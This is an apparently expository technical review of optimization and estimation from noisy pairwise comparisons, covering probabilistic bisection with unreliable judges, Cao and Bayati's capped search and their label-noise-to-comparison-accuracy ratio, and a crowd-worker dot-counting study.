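*Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons* (Chayti, El Bakkali and Saadi, 2026) gives a way to estimate the gap between two options from comparisons alone. The optimizer repeats a comparison until the answer changes, then counts the identical answers before the change. For a Bradley–Terry judge, the estimated gap is γ times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, with one term for each of those answers. If the judge prefers A three times and then B, the estimate is 1.83γ in favor of A. The formula works because the log-odds of a vote for A is the sum of (p^r − (1−p)^r)/r over r = 1, 2, 3, …, where p is the chance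 of a vote for A and p^r is the chance that the first r votes all go to A.

These estimates are exactly right on average for any gap, but they are very noisy. Near a tie, each one takes three votes on average and has a standard deviation of about 1.46γ. Estimating a small gap this way therefore takes about 60% more votes than estimating it equally well from the simple share of votes, and the inverse-square law still applies.

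The estimator requires knowing γ and the form of the judge's noise. It also requires the judge to be noisy, since a noiseless judge's answer never changes.

Chayti and colleagues use the estimator to search over losses with sharp corners. Their method needs about d/r² times as many votes as the best score-based method needs noisy scores, where d is the number of settings and r is the largest gap-to-noise ratio. With ten settings and gaps no larger than a tenth of the noise, that is a factor of about 1,000. Jamieson and colleagues found that noisy scores are no better than votes, but they assume a fresh error for every score. In the newer comparison, the two designs' scores can share their random error, so most of it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

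### When the votes come from different people

The size of a gap matters most when one design has to suit many people. Chen and colleagues give an example with two users, here called Ana and Ben, who vote equally often on a single setting z. Each user's slope is the amount their loss rises when z rises by one unit.

| | Ana's slope | Ben's slope | Average slope | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
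| Case 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | lower z |
| Case 2 | 1 | −3 | −1 | raise z |

If both users are exact judges, Ana always votes for the lower setting and Ben always votes for the higher one. The votes split evenly in both cases, so we can't tell which way to move z, however many votes we collect. Any rule for choosing a direction is wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

Suppose Ana and Ben are both Bradley–Terry judges with γ = 1, and the optimizer compares z = 0 with z = 0.1. In case 1, Ana votes for the lower setting 57.4% of the time and Ben 47.5%, for an average of 52.5%. In case 2, they vote for it 52.5% and 42.6% of the time, for an average of 47.5%. The optimizer needs about 4,300 votes to detect a margin this small, but the votes favor the right setting on average in both cases. Ana's stronger preference in case 1 makes her votes more consistent, so they outweigh Ben's.

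Removing the noise would destroy this information. If the optimizer asked each user the same question 10,000 times and kept only the two majority answers, Ana's would almost certainly be "lower" and Ben's "higher" in both cases, so the answers would be almost no help in telling the cases apart. Majority voting fails here because it makes each judge exact, which is a different reason from the one Richtárik and Mahran give.

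Settings that are very far apart have the same effect. When the two settings differ by 10 units, both users are almost certain of their answers, and the lower setting wins 50.002% of the votes in case 1. The margin is largest, at about 0.11, when the settings differ by about 0.85 units. About 200 votes are enough at that distance.

So keeping the candidates far apart, which was good advice for one patient and one lens, can mislead an optimizer serving a group. Suppose three people share an office, and their ideal temperatures are 18, 18 and 24 degrees. If discomfort is the squared distance from the ideal, 20 degrees gives the lowest average discomfort. Votes between two close temperatures balance when the midpoint is 20, because the third person's discomfort changes twice as fast there as each of the others'. Votes between two widely separated temperatures depend mostly on which side of the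 midpoint each person's ideal falls, so the two people who prefer 18 move the result towards 18.

Asking each person several times, and keeping all the answers, recovers some of the lost information about strength. But *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) proves that, for any fixed number of Bradley–Terry votes per person, two populations can produce the same distribution of votes even though their true rankings are opposite.

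Suppose, for example, that a fifth of people prefer A by 4γ and everyone else prefers B by 0.49γ. The votes split evenly, although A is better by 0.41γ on average. If everyone's preferences are reversed, the votes still split evenly, but B is better. Collecting two votes from each person doesn't distinguish these populations either, because both have the same shares of people who vote AA, BB or one of each. Three votes each would distinguish them, but some other pair of populations would still give identical results.

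## Finding a true value by bisection with an unreliable judge

Only the patient at the optician's could say which lens was best. But a quantity such as the height of a building has a true value whatever the judge thinks, and a tester can search for that value using comparisons alone.

In the simplest case that Cao and Bayati analyze, the true value is a point on a line, and the tester knows only a range that contains it. The tester picks a query point, places one candidate Δ/2 below it and another Δ/2 above, and asks a judge which candidate is better. The judge tends to choose the one nearer the true value, so a vote for the upper candidate suggests that the true value lies above the query point. The midpoint error e is the distance from the query point to the true value.

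If the judge is never wrong, each answer rules out half of the range. Suppose the value lies between 0 and 100 and the tester wants it to within 1. The first question is at 50 and the second at 25 or 75. After six answers the remaining range is about 1.6 wide, so its middle is within 0.8 of the true value. For a range of width R and a target precision ε, bisection takes log₂(R/ε) − 1 questions, rounded up. Halving ε adds one question. The separation Δ makes no difference, because a perfect judge can tell any two candidates apart.

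Ordinary bisection works poorly with an imperfect judge, because one wrong answer discards the half of the range that contains the true value, and later answers cannot recover it. If each answer is right nine times in ten, all the answers in a six-step search are right only 53% of the time.

### Bisection that allows for mistakes

Probabilistic bisection never rules out any possible value completely. *Asynchronous Decentralized 20 Questions for Adaptive Search* (2015) traces the method to Horstein, who proposed it in 1963 as a way to send messages over a channel that sometimes flips a bit.

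The tester keeps a probability distribution over the true value and always queries its median. Suppose each answer is right with probability 0.8, and every value between 0 and 100 is equally likely at first. The answer at 50 is "higher". The tester multiplies the probability density above 50 by 1.6 and the density below it by 0.4, so 80% of the probability now lies above 50. The new median is 68.75, which the tester queries next. If the answer there is "lower", the same kind of update moves the median back to about 57. A wrong answer slows the search, but later answers can outweigh it.

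Horstein's analysis was heuristic. About fifty years later, Rolf Waeber and colleagues proved that the median approaches the true value exponentially fast. Their proof assumes that the judge's accuracy is known and the same at every query point. Human accuracy usually varies between query points, because it depends on the utility gap between the two candidates.

### Three ways to reach a coin toss

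The utility gap can vanish for three different reasons:

- The two candidates coincide, so there is nothing to choose between.
- The candidates are equally far from the truth, on opposite sides of it.
- Both candidates are so far from the truth that the judge's scale has flattened, and one looks as bad as the other.

Only the second kind of tie shows that the query point is close to the true value. The first depends on the separation the tester chose, and the third happens when the search is far from the true value.

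Absolute error gives a simple example of the second kind. If the judge scores each candidate by its distance from the truth, the utility gap is 2e as long as the truth lies between the candidates. Once both are on the same side of it, the gap stays at Δ. With Δ = 1 and judge noise γ = 1, the Bradley–Terry model and the usual standard of proof give these numbers:

| Midpoint error e | Utility gap | Accuracy | Votes needed |
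|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.690 | about 73 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.599 | about 270 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.550 | about 1,060 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.525 | about 4,200 |

Moving the lenses apart made every query easier, but with absolute error, a wider separation helps only when both candidates are on the same side of the true value. In that case, a separation of 1 keeps accuracy at 0.731 no matter how far the candidates are from the true value.

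For the flattened scale, Cao and Bayati give the utility ½ − 1/(1 + exp(−distance)), which is zero at the truth and falls towards −½ far away. Two candidates at distances of 5 and 6, on the same side, differ in utility by only 0.004, so a judge with γ = 1 picks the nearer one 50.1% of the time. The judge is equally inaccurate when two candidates with the same separation have a midpoint 0.009 from the truth, so a tester who sees only the votes can't tell a midpoint error of 5.5 from one of 0.009.

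Very wide pairs can cause the same problem. If two candidates are 20 apart and their midpoint is 1 away from the truth, their distances from the truth are 9 and 11, and their utilities differ by about 0.0001.

### Voting until there is a verdict

Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016), in *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*, deal with fading accuracy by repeating each question. The tester keeps a running lead, the number of votes for one candidate minus the number for the other, and stops when the lead after n votes reaches

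√(2n · ln((n + 1)/η))

Here η is the allowed chance that a judge who is guessing ever produces a verdict. For η = 0.1, a verdict requires a split of 69 to 31 after 100 votes, 568 to 432 after 1,000, or 5,240 to 4,760 after 10,000. The boundary has to rise because the tester checks it after every vote and a guessing judge's lead tends to move further from zero over time.

The lead from a real preference grows in proportion to n, while the boundary grows only slightly faster than √n, so any real preference, however small, eventually produces a verdict. Statisticians call this a test of power one. The verdict points the wrong way with probability at most η/2, so with η = 0.1 each verdict is at least 95% accurate at every query point except the true value itself. The tester can then run probabilistic bisection on the verdicts, updating with a fixed accuracy between 0.5 and 0.95.

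Queries near the true value need many votes. For the four midpoint errors in the table, the average lead reaches the boundary after about 95, 430, 2,000 and 9,200 votes. A search that made all four queries would use more than three quarters of its votes on the last one.

Frazier and colleagues prove that the distance to the truth shrinks exponentially with the number of verdicts, but not always with the number of votes. If accuracy stays above some fixed level greater than one half, the error also falls exponentially with the number of votes. If the margin grows at least in proportion to e near the truth, the error after T votes shrinks almost as fast as 1/√T, where the estimate is an average of all the query points, weighted toward those that took more votes.

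A query exactly at the truth may never produce a verdict, and no finite number of votes can prove that it never will. Frazier and colleagues assume that no query lands exactly at the truth, and note that a small random change to the range is enough to ensure this. A query can still land extremely close to the truth and take an enormous number of votes.

Cao and Bayati therefore put a cap on the votes at each query. Their algorithm works as follows:

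1. Start with a probability distribution over the range, for example a uniform one, and query its median.
2. Collect votes until the lead reaches the boundary.
3. Update the distribution with the verdict and move to the new median.
4. If m votes at one query produce no verdict, stop and report that query point as the answer.
5. After K verdicts, stop and report the median.

With suitable K and m, the answer is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ, and the search never uses more than K·m votes. K grows with the logarithm of 1/(εδ) and is smaller if the starting distribution puts a lot of probability near the truth. The number of votes needed depends mostly on m.

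### The decay exponent

The cost depends on how quickly accuracy fades near the truth. Cao and Bayati assume that, within some distance of the truth,

utility gap ≥ λ · e^κ

where λ is a positive constant and κ, the decay exponent, is greater than 0 and at most 1. The margin then also shrinks no faster than e^κ. For absolute error, κ is 1. With a smaller κ, the judge stays accurate until the query is very close to the truth. In the limiting case of κ = 0, accuracy never fades to chance.

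Under this assumption, the search takes on the order of ε^(−2κ) votes, ignoring logarithms, because the margin at distance ε is about ε^κ and the votes needed follow the inverse-square law. Making ε ten times smaller multiplies the votes by about 100 if κ = 1 and by about 10 if κ = ½. If accuracy instead stays above a fixed level greater than one half, the number of votes grows only with the logarithm of 1/(δε), apart from a still smaller logarithmic factor. The search then needs nearly as few votes as bisection with a perfect judge.

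No other search can improve on the power of ε in general. *Algorithmic Connections Between Active Learning and Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Ramdas and Singh, 2015) reports a matching limit for the closely related problem of finding the point on a line where noisy labels switch from mostly minus to mostly plus. In the terms used here, the best achievable error after T votes is of order T^(−1/(2κ)), again ignoring logarithms. The paper also describes a search that reaches this rate even when κ is unknown. The search splits a fixed number of votes equally among several rounds, spreads each round's queries evenly over the current interval, and halves the interval's radius for the next round.

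A tester can avoid needing κ by looking only for a query point where the judge's votes split almost evenly. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, consider a row of n coins, sorted by their chance of landing heads, and look for the place where that chance crosses a target. Finding it to within h in probability takes of order log(n)/h² flips. Applied to a judge, with a target of one half, this method would find the near-even split. But the tester would still need to know how fast the margin shrinks to work out how far that point is from the truth. The method also requires the coins to be in order, and a flattened scale breaks that order because the vote share returns towards one half far from the truth.

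### Is the exponent at most 1?

Cao and Bayati defend the limit κ ≤ 1 by comparing the judge with a single noisy measurement. Suppose a tester measures the true value once, with a normally distributed error, and chooses whichever candidate is nearer the measurement. If the error has a standard deviation of 1, the tester picks the better candidate 54% of the time at e = 0.1 and 52% at e = 0.05. The margin over 50% is proportional to e, so κ = 1. Cao and Bayati argue that people should do at least as well because they also have other information, and that if they didn't, the tester could collect more measurements.

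This shows when a judge is worth consulting, but not how judges behave, because a judge comparing two candidates has no measurement to use and may know less than a measurement would provide.

The geometry gives a better reason to expect κ = 1. Moving the midpoint a small distance e from the truth brings one candidate e closer to the truth and takes the other e further away. The utility gap is therefore about 2e times the slope of the judge's scale at distance Δ/2. If Δ is fixed and that slope is finite and nonzero, κ is exactly 1 for both squared and absolute error.

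By the same reasoning, an exponent below 1 needs a special explanation. Under Cao and Bayati's Gumbel noise, the scale would have to be infinitely steep at exactly the candidates' distance. The "spikier" noise that Jamieson and colleagues described could also produce a smaller exponent, but Gumbel noise isn't spiky in that way.

The exponent κ can exceed 1 where the sensory response has zero slope. *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* (May and Solomon, 2013) analyzes observers who choose the larger of two stimuli. As observers become more sensitive, their accuracy usually approaches what a linear response would give, which corresponds to κ = 1. The exception is where the response has zero slope, as in detecting very faint contrast. If the response grows with the square of the contrast, halving the contrast divides the margin by four and multiplies the number of votes needed by 16.

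A judge who considers any small error good enough is a more extreme case. If both candidates fall within that tolerance, the judge has no preference, so the votes split evenly throughout a region around the true value. Moving the candidates far enough apart that at least one is outside the tolerance makes the votes informative again.

The proof of the ε^(−2κ) bound also holds for κ above 1. With κ = 2, the search would still work but would take on the order of 1/ε⁴ votes. The restriction to κ ≤ 1 matters more when Cao and Bayati use κ to decide whether comparisons are worth more than further labels.

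### Treating no verdict as an answer

If the votes at a query point reach the cap without a verdict, the algorithm reports that point as the true value, to within ε. The cap is high enough that this is very unlikely to happen at any point more than ε from the true value, so failing to detect a difference is better evidence here than it usually is.

Let b be the smallest average lead per vote (twice the margin) at any query more than ε from the true value. Cao and Bayati set the cap, m votes, so that the boundary is at most b·m/2 when the cap is reached. At a distant query the average lead is then at least b·m, twice that bound, so the lead can stay below the boundary only if it falls short of its average by half or more. The chance of this is at most exp(−m·b²/8). They make m large enough that this chance is at most δ/(2K) at each query, and so at most δ/2 over all K queries. The other δ/2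 allows for a wrong answer after K verdicts.

In the absolute-error example with ε = 0.1 and η = δ = 0.1, b is about 0.1 and the cap is about 9,200 votes, for any K up to a few thousand. A query exactly 0.1 from the truth would have an average lead of about 917 by then, with a standard deviation of 96. The boundary is at 459, nearly five standard deviations lower. At e = 0.05 the average lead is about 460, so the algorithm stops there roughly half the time. (The 9,200 comes from the exact accuracy curve. The more cautious constants in the theorem would put the cap above 80,000.)

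A tester who knows the accuracy curve well enough to set this cap could get the same precision with fewer votes. Near the truth, the vote share differs from one half by about e/2, so an even split of 400 votes puts the query within about 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence. The cap is much higher because the theorem uses only a lower limit on the margin, covers every query in the search, and uses a boundary that is valid after any number of votes.

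### How the inference can fail

The tester has to choose m before the search starts, which requires knowing κ, the constants that go with it, and the weakest preference the judge will show anywhere in the range. If the judge is noisier than the tester believes, the algorithm can stop far from the true value and still return a precise answer.

If the judge guesses on every vote and η = 0.1, there is at least a 90% chance that the first query, in the middle of the range, never produces a verdict. The algorithm then reports the middle of the range as the true value. A judge who knows something can cause nearly the same failure. If γ is 10 instead of the assumed 1, and Δ is still 1, the utility gap never exceeds 1. The average lead per vote therefore never exceeds 0.05, and about half of all distant queries reach the 9,200-vote cap without a verdict.

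A flattened scale does the same. Cao and Bayati's theorem allows for it, because b covers every query more than ε from the truth, including distant ones, but the cap can then be very large. On their flattened scale, with Δ = γ = 1 and ε = 0.1, a cap based only on queries near the truth would be about 210,000 votes. If the search might also visit a point 5.5 from the truth, the cap has to be about 35 million. With the smaller cap, the tester would almost certainly get no verdict at that point, and would report a value that is off by 5.5 as accurate to 0.1.

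*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026), by contrast, counts a run that reaches its cap as not having met the stopping criterion. Its method looks for the best of several alternatives and stops when a bound on the chance of a poor choice falls to 0.10, or when a fixed budget of extra comparisons runs out. Between 28% and 70% of runs stop because of the bound. Treating the cap this way is right when it comes from a budget, because a missing verdict is evidence of nearness only if the tester has good reason to believe that a distant query would have produced one.

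A search can estimate the judge's accuracy as it goes instead of assuming it, but the estimate is least reliable near the true value. Rodriguez and Ludkovski (2017), in *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding*, ask for a batch of votes at each query and estimate accuracy from the size of the majority. Since a majority can't be smaller than one half, the estimate is too high near a tie. With ten votes from a judge who is guessing, the majority averages 62% of the votes. The updates are then too confident, and the errors build up. In their experiments, choosing the next query partly at random, instead of always at the median, helped prevent this. They also found that the power-one test performs poorly when the total number of votes is small.

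Comparing the judge's hesitation at several points is more reliable than interpreting it at one. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) studies judges who may decline to answer. If the abstention rate rises steadily towards the truth, the tester can move towards it using the abstentions alone. But if the judge abstains 68% of the time at every point between 0.2 and 0.4, the tester can't tell from the abstentions where in that interval the truth lies.

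The same idea can be used to check Cao and Bayati's stopping rule. If the algorithm stops because the truth is nearby, queries a little to either side should quickly produce verdicts that point back towards the stopping point. In the absolute-error example, a query 0.3 from the truth typically takes about 180 votes, or 2% of the cap. If the algorithm stops because the judge is guessing or the scale is flattened, these nearby queries would usually give no verdict either.

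Yan and colleagues avoid the problem with a search that doesn't treat a missing verdict as a reason to stop. They query the middle of the current interval and the points a quarter of the way in from each end. The outer two points are half an interval apart, so the true value is always at least a quarter of an interval from one of them, and a verdict there takes relatively few votes. Each verdict lets the tester discard a quarter of the interval, and the search ends when the interval is narrow enough. The number of votes needed is of the same order as for the best search that knows κ, but this search doesn't need κ or any other noise parameter. If the judge only guesses, it will usually keep running without a result rather than return a wrong one.

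## Comparisons or more labels: the label-noise-to-comparison-accuracy ratio

A bisection search needs only comparisons, but most people who build a predictive model start with labels, which are direct answers or measurements for single examples. A carmaker that wants to know what buyers would pay for an electric car can get labels from a survey or from past sales. Once it has fitted a first model, it can spend the rest of its budget on more labels or on having someone compare the predictions of candidate models. Cao and Bayati proposed the label-noise-to-comparison-accuracy ratio, or LNCA ratio, as a way to decide between the two.

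In their version of the example, each car has about 50 recorded attributes, such as range and charging speed, but only five to eight of them affect what buyers would pay. The labels are very noisy because buyers round to $40,000 or $45,000, anchor on prices they have seen recently, or misread the specification, and because sale prices also depend on discounts, financing and trade-ins. A manager choosing the more plausible of two predictions doesn't have to come up with a figure, so rounding and anchoring should matter much less, but the manager can still misread the specification.

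With enough noise, a fitted model can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Cao and Bayati simulate a demand model in which the true coefficient for price is −0.5 and the estimate from 2,000 labels is +0.47, as if higher prices attracted buyers. Any manager would reject that model at once. (The settings they state can't explain so large an error, however. With 1,000 features of standard deviation 100 and label noise of 200, even ordinary least squares would have a standard error of only about 0.06.)

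### The two-stage method

A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds the results. It is sparse if only s of its d coefficients are nonzero. Lasso, a standard way to fit such a model, minimizes the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. This penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

In the first stage, Lasso uses noisy labels to select the relevant features. Let σ be the label noise and β the size of the smallest relevant coefficient. If the irrelevant features are not too closely correlated with the relevant ones, on the order of σ²·log(d)/β² labels are enough to find the right set with high probability. This number doesn't depend on the target precision ε, because this stage only has to identify the relevant features, not estimate their coefficients to that precision.

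The second stage uses the judge's comparisons to refine the s selected coefficients one at a time, with the capped bisection search from the previous section. The overall error is the square root of the sum of the coefficients' squared errors, so each coefficient has to be within ε/√s of its true value.

Few people can look at two coefficients and say which is better, so the judge compares predictions for a particular example instead. If only one relevant feature of the example is nonzero, the prediction determines that feature's coefficient. Otherwise, the tester picks s different examples, finds the right prediction for each by bisection, and solves the resulting equations for the coefficients.

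The choice of examples greatly affects the error in the estimates. Suppose only range and charging speed affect the price, and we code each as +1 for good and −1 for bad. Relative to an average car, a car with long range and fast charging is worth a + b, and one with long range and slow charging is worth a − b. If the search finds both values to within $100, the errors in a and b add up to at most $100. But if the second car charges only slightly more slowly than the first, coded as 0.9 instead of −1, the tester has to divide the difference between the two values by 0.1 to get b, so errors of $100 in each value can produce an error of $2,000 in b.

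*Regression with Comparisons* (2018) also combines direct labels with comparisons, but its judges compare two examples rather than two predictions for one example. Their answers rank the examples, and the direct labels then supply the numerical values.

### Extra features and missed features

Lasso can make two kinds of mistake, and the second stage can correct only one. If Lasso includes an irrelevant feature, such as paint color, the comparisons push its coefficient towards zero, which takes one additional search. If Lasso leaves out a relevant feature, such as range, the comparisons can't recover it, because they only adjust coefficients Lasso has selected. A missed coefficient of 0.5 leaves an overall error of at least 0.5, however many comparisons follow. Cao and Bayati therefore recommend a mild penalty in the first stage, which lets in some irrelevant features but misses fewer relevant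 ones.

Language-model training offers a loose parallel. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) divided a fixed budget between example answers for a model to imitate and pairs of answers marked better or worse. Below about 1,000 examples, spending everything on example answers worked best. Larger budgets were better spent mostly on pairs, but spending everything on pairs did badly in mathematics. Spending a tenth of the budget or less on example answers first improved results on mathematics benchmarks by 15–20%. The pairs did little to teach the models to reason step by step in the required format, much as comparisons can't add a feature that Lasso has missed.

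### Deriving the condition

Suppose the carmaker buys only labels. With n labels, the error of Lasso is of order σ·√(s/n), ignoring logarithms, so reaching precision ε takes about

σ²·s/ε² labels.

Now suppose it buys comparisons for the second stage. Each coefficient needs a precision of ε/√s. If accuracy fades with decay exponent κ, one search takes on the order of (√s/ε)^(2κ) = s^κ/ε^(2κ) comparisons, and s searches take about

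s^(1+κ)/ε^(2κ) comparisons.

Comparisons are the better purchase when the second number is smaller than the first. Rearranging gives the LNCA condition:

σ²/s^κ ≳ ε^(2−2κ)

The left side is the LNCA ratio. The sign ≳ means "at least, up to a constant factor and logarithms". The condition omits the first-stage labels because their number stays fixed while the other two grow as ε shrinks, so it applies only when ε is small enough.

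For ten relevant features, taking the constant to be 1, the condition gives these thresholds:

| κ | Comparisons needed if ε is ten times smaller | Comparisons win if σ exceeds (ε = 0.1) | Comparisons win if σ exceeds (ε = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about the same | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| ½ | 10 times as many | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 100 times as many | 3.2 | 3.2 |

It always takes 100 times as many labels. At κ = 0, the judge's accuracy never falls to chance, and comparisons are better whenever the noise in a single label is larger than the precision wanted, which is nearly always true. For any κ below 1, comparisons are better once the target is precise enough. At κ = 1, ε cancels out of the condition, which becomes σ² ≳ s.

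The factor s^κ counts against comparisons because a label for an ordinary example carries information about all s coefficients, while a comparison that isolates one coefficient gives no information about the others. But by Cao and Bayati's bound for general examples, a balanced set like the first pair of cars would cancel s^κ, as long as the manager judges those predictions just as sharply.

### Absolute error and the missing judge noise

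Cao and Bayati's leading example is a judge who relies on absolute error, for whom κ is 1. In that case, comparisons reduce the cost by at most a constant factor, and making ε ten times smaller multiplies the cost by 100 whether the carmaker buys labels or comparisons.

The size of that factor follows from the arithmetic of votes. For judge noise γ and a small midpoint error e, the margin is about e/(2γ) and the share of n votes scatters by about 1/(2√n), so the votes locate the truth with a standard deviation of about γ/√n. The average of n direct measurements locates it with a standard deviation of σ/√n. One comparison is therefore worth about σ²/γ² labels when there is a single coefficient. With s coefficients, refined one at a time, comparisons win if

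σ² > s·γ²

Suppose the labels have a standard deviation of $5,000 and six features matter. The manager's γ then has to be below about $2,040. A manager at that limit picks the better of two predictions 73% of the time when one is $2,000 closer to the truth than the other. That seems achievable for someone who knows the market, but the LNCA ratio doesn't show that this accuracy is required.

Leaving out γ also makes the condition depend on the unit of measurement. At κ = 1 it compares σ², in squared dollars, with s, a count. If prices are in thousands of dollars, σ² is 25, which exceeds 6, so the carmaker should buy comparisons. If they are in tens of thousands, σ² is 0.25, so the carmaker should buy labels. Dividing σ by γ removes the problem, since both are in dollars.

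The full bound does contain γ. It multiplies the number of comparisons by 1/c², where c is a constant that depends on the judge. For a noisy judge, c is inversely proportional to γ, so doubling the judge noise quadruples the number of comparisons. Cao and Bayati drop c when they simplify the bound to get the ratio. A more useful version for noisy judges would be

σ²/s^κ ≳ (γ/λ)² · ε^(2−2κ)

where λ is the constant from the last section that sets the size of the utility gap near the truth.

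Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, studied scoring items by asking people either to give each item a number or to say which of two items ranks higher, with normally distributed errors in both cases. The best achievable error depends in the same way on the number of items and the number of answers for both methods, so comparisons are more accurate only if their noise is low enough. We can't use the theorem to work out how low in practice, because its upper and lower bounds on the error from comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000. For classification, Yona, Moran and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Label Comparisons*, proved that asking which of two labels fits an example better can't reduce the number of examples needed in the worst case.

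### The condition against simulations

Cao and Bayati tested the two-stage method on simulated data with d = 100 features, of which s = 10 mattered. The simulated judge had γ = 1 and a utility gap of exactly e^κ. Lasso first received a number of labels proportional to σ²·log(d), and comparisons then refined each coefficient to a precision of 0.1. For a fair test, a second Lasso received only labels, as many as the two-stage method's labels and comparisons combined. Cao and Bayati ran each setting 30 times and took the median ratio of the two methods' errors.

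At κ = 0, the two-stage method was far more accurate. Its advantage shrank as κ rose, and beyond some threshold the extra labels did better. To predict that threshold, we substitute the overall precision, 0.1 × √10 (about 0.316), and s = 10 into the bare condition, which gives κ ≤ ½ + log₁₀(σ).

| Label noise σ | Comparisons won up to κ of about | Condition predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
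| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 1.2, so always |

The condition puts the three cases in the right order but is too generous to comparisons in each. At σ = 5 it recommends comparisons for every κ allowed by the theory, while in the simulation labels were better over about a third of that range. (Cao and Bayati once describe 1, 2 and 5 as variances. If that is right, the predictions are 0.5, 0.65 and 0.85, which are closer but still too high.)

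The formula leaves out constants, so it is likely to be somewhat generous. The bisection search also takes more votes than simple arithmetic suggests. In the last section's example, an even split of 400 votes could establish a precision of 0.1, but the algorithm's cap was about 9,200 votes.

But no single constant would make the prediction match the simulations, because the comparison side of the condition would have to be about 4 times larger at σ = 1 and about 13 times larger at σ = 5. The first-stage labels probably explain part of this. The two-stage method uses 25 times as many labels to find the features at σ = 5 as at σ = 1, and the pure Lasso can use the same number to improve its accuracy. The condition ignores the first-stage labels, which is reasonable when ε is very small but apparently not when it is 0.1.

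The simulations also confirm that γ matters. With σ = 2, the threshold was about 0.5 for γ = 0.8 and about 0.3 for γ = 1.1, while the condition without γ² predicts 0.8 for both. With γ² included, the condition predicts a drop of 0.14, not far from the observed 0.2. The threshold also fell when Cao and Bayati raised the number of relevant features from 10 to 20 and 50. The condition predicts this fall too, giving thresholds of 0.80, 0.65 and 0.45 respectively.

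These simulations test the arithmetic for a judge with a given κ, but they can't show which κ real judges have. When κ is close to 1, as absolute error implies, labels do better than comparisons in the simulations at all three noise levels. But a judge who used absolute error would be somewhat easier to learn from than the simulated one, because absolute error gives a utility gap of 2e instead of e.

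Cao and Bayati suggest estimating σ and κ from a small pilot before committing the budget. σ is easy to estimate from the scatter of the labels around the first fit, but κ is harder. Suppose γ = 1, the utility gap is exactly e^κ, and the tester only wants to know whether κ is ½ or 1. Among distances below 1, the two differ most at about 0.2 from the truth, where accuracy is 61% if κ is ½ and 55% if κ is 1. Telling them apart by the usual statistical standard takes about 700 comparisons, which is too many for a small pilot.

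### What a comparison costs

The LNCA condition counts answers, so it treats one comparison as costing as much as one label. Cao and Bayati call this convention conservative, because a comparison is typically cheaper. If a comparison costs r times as much as a label, the right side of the condition should be multiplied by r.

Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, found that people took 10.7 seconds to compare two paintings and 27.3 seconds to rate one, though only five people took part. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about emotions, put the cost of a comparison at about 60% of that of a full rating. At that ratio (r = 0.6), the label noise σ needed to justify comparisons falls by less than a quarter, because the condition depends on σ².

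Other studies found that comparing saved little or no time. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants were not significantly faster at comparing than at rating, and they had about twice as much to read when comparing. The art experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) took a median of 12 to 46 seconds to rate a painting, depending on the expert, and 21 to 28 seconds to compare a pair.

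Shah and colleagues measured time and errors in seven online tasks, each with 100 people. The comparison version was faster in every task, by a factor of between 1.4 and 3.6, but it showed the questions in pairs. If each question appeared in only one pair, people gave half as many answers, and the time per answer was shorter in only four of the seven tasks. The gain in accuracy is more convincing. People who compared the distances between cities were wrong 17% of the time, while those who estimated each distance separately put the pairs in the wrong order 46% of the time.

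Most of these studies compared two separate items, whereas the carmaker's manager reads about one car and sees two prices, so the comparison adds little reading. But the carmaker may already have thousands of sales records, and those labels cost almost nothing. The relative cost of comparisons and labels therefore has to be estimated for each case.

Whether comparisons pay off also depends on who makes them. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a pair of chatbot answers with a human preference costs about $1.30, while a pair that language models both write and judge costs one or two cents. If a carmaker could replace its manager with a model that judged as well for a hundredth of the price, comparisons would pay off at a tenth of the label noise. But the number of comparisons needed grows with γ², so a model with ten times the manager's noise would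 need a hundred times as many, which would cancel the saving.

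## Crowd workers counting dots

To apply the LNCA condition, a tester must know how noisy people's labels are and how quickly their judgment gets worse near the truth. Cao and Bayati estimated both on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. One group of workers looked at squares of scattered dots and typed in an estimate of how many each contained. The other group saw the same squares with two numbers and picked the one they thought was closer to the true count. The study collected 500 answers across 50 tasks.

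One square held 32 dots, and the options were 55 and 35. A harder one held 36 dots, and the options were 45 and 25, which are wrong by 9 and 11. The midpoint error e is 13 dots in the first case and 1 in the second.

### Fitting the curve

Cao and Bayati assumed that a worker picks the closer number with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a·e^κ))

Here κ is the decay exponent from the bisection search, and a is an accuracy scale equal to λ/γ, where λ is the size of the utility gap near the truth and γ is the judge noise.

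They fitted the curve by maximum likelihood, trying many combinations of a and κ and keeping the one that made the observed answers most probable. Each combination's score was the sum of log p for every correct answer and log(1 − p) for every wrong one. For the label noise σ, they squared the difference between each direct estimate and the true number, averaged the squares and took the square root.

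To see how much the results could have varied by chance, they drew 500 random samples from the actual answers and repeated the fit on each.

| Quantity | Mean estimate | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay exponent κ | 0.328 | 0.061 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy scale a | 0.132 | 0.006 | 0.08 |
| Label noise σ | 29.7 | 4.6 | 2.1 |

The unit of σ is slightly uncertain. Workers had to give a number of dots, but the description of this step mentions a "percentage of total area". The calculations below assume σ is in dots.

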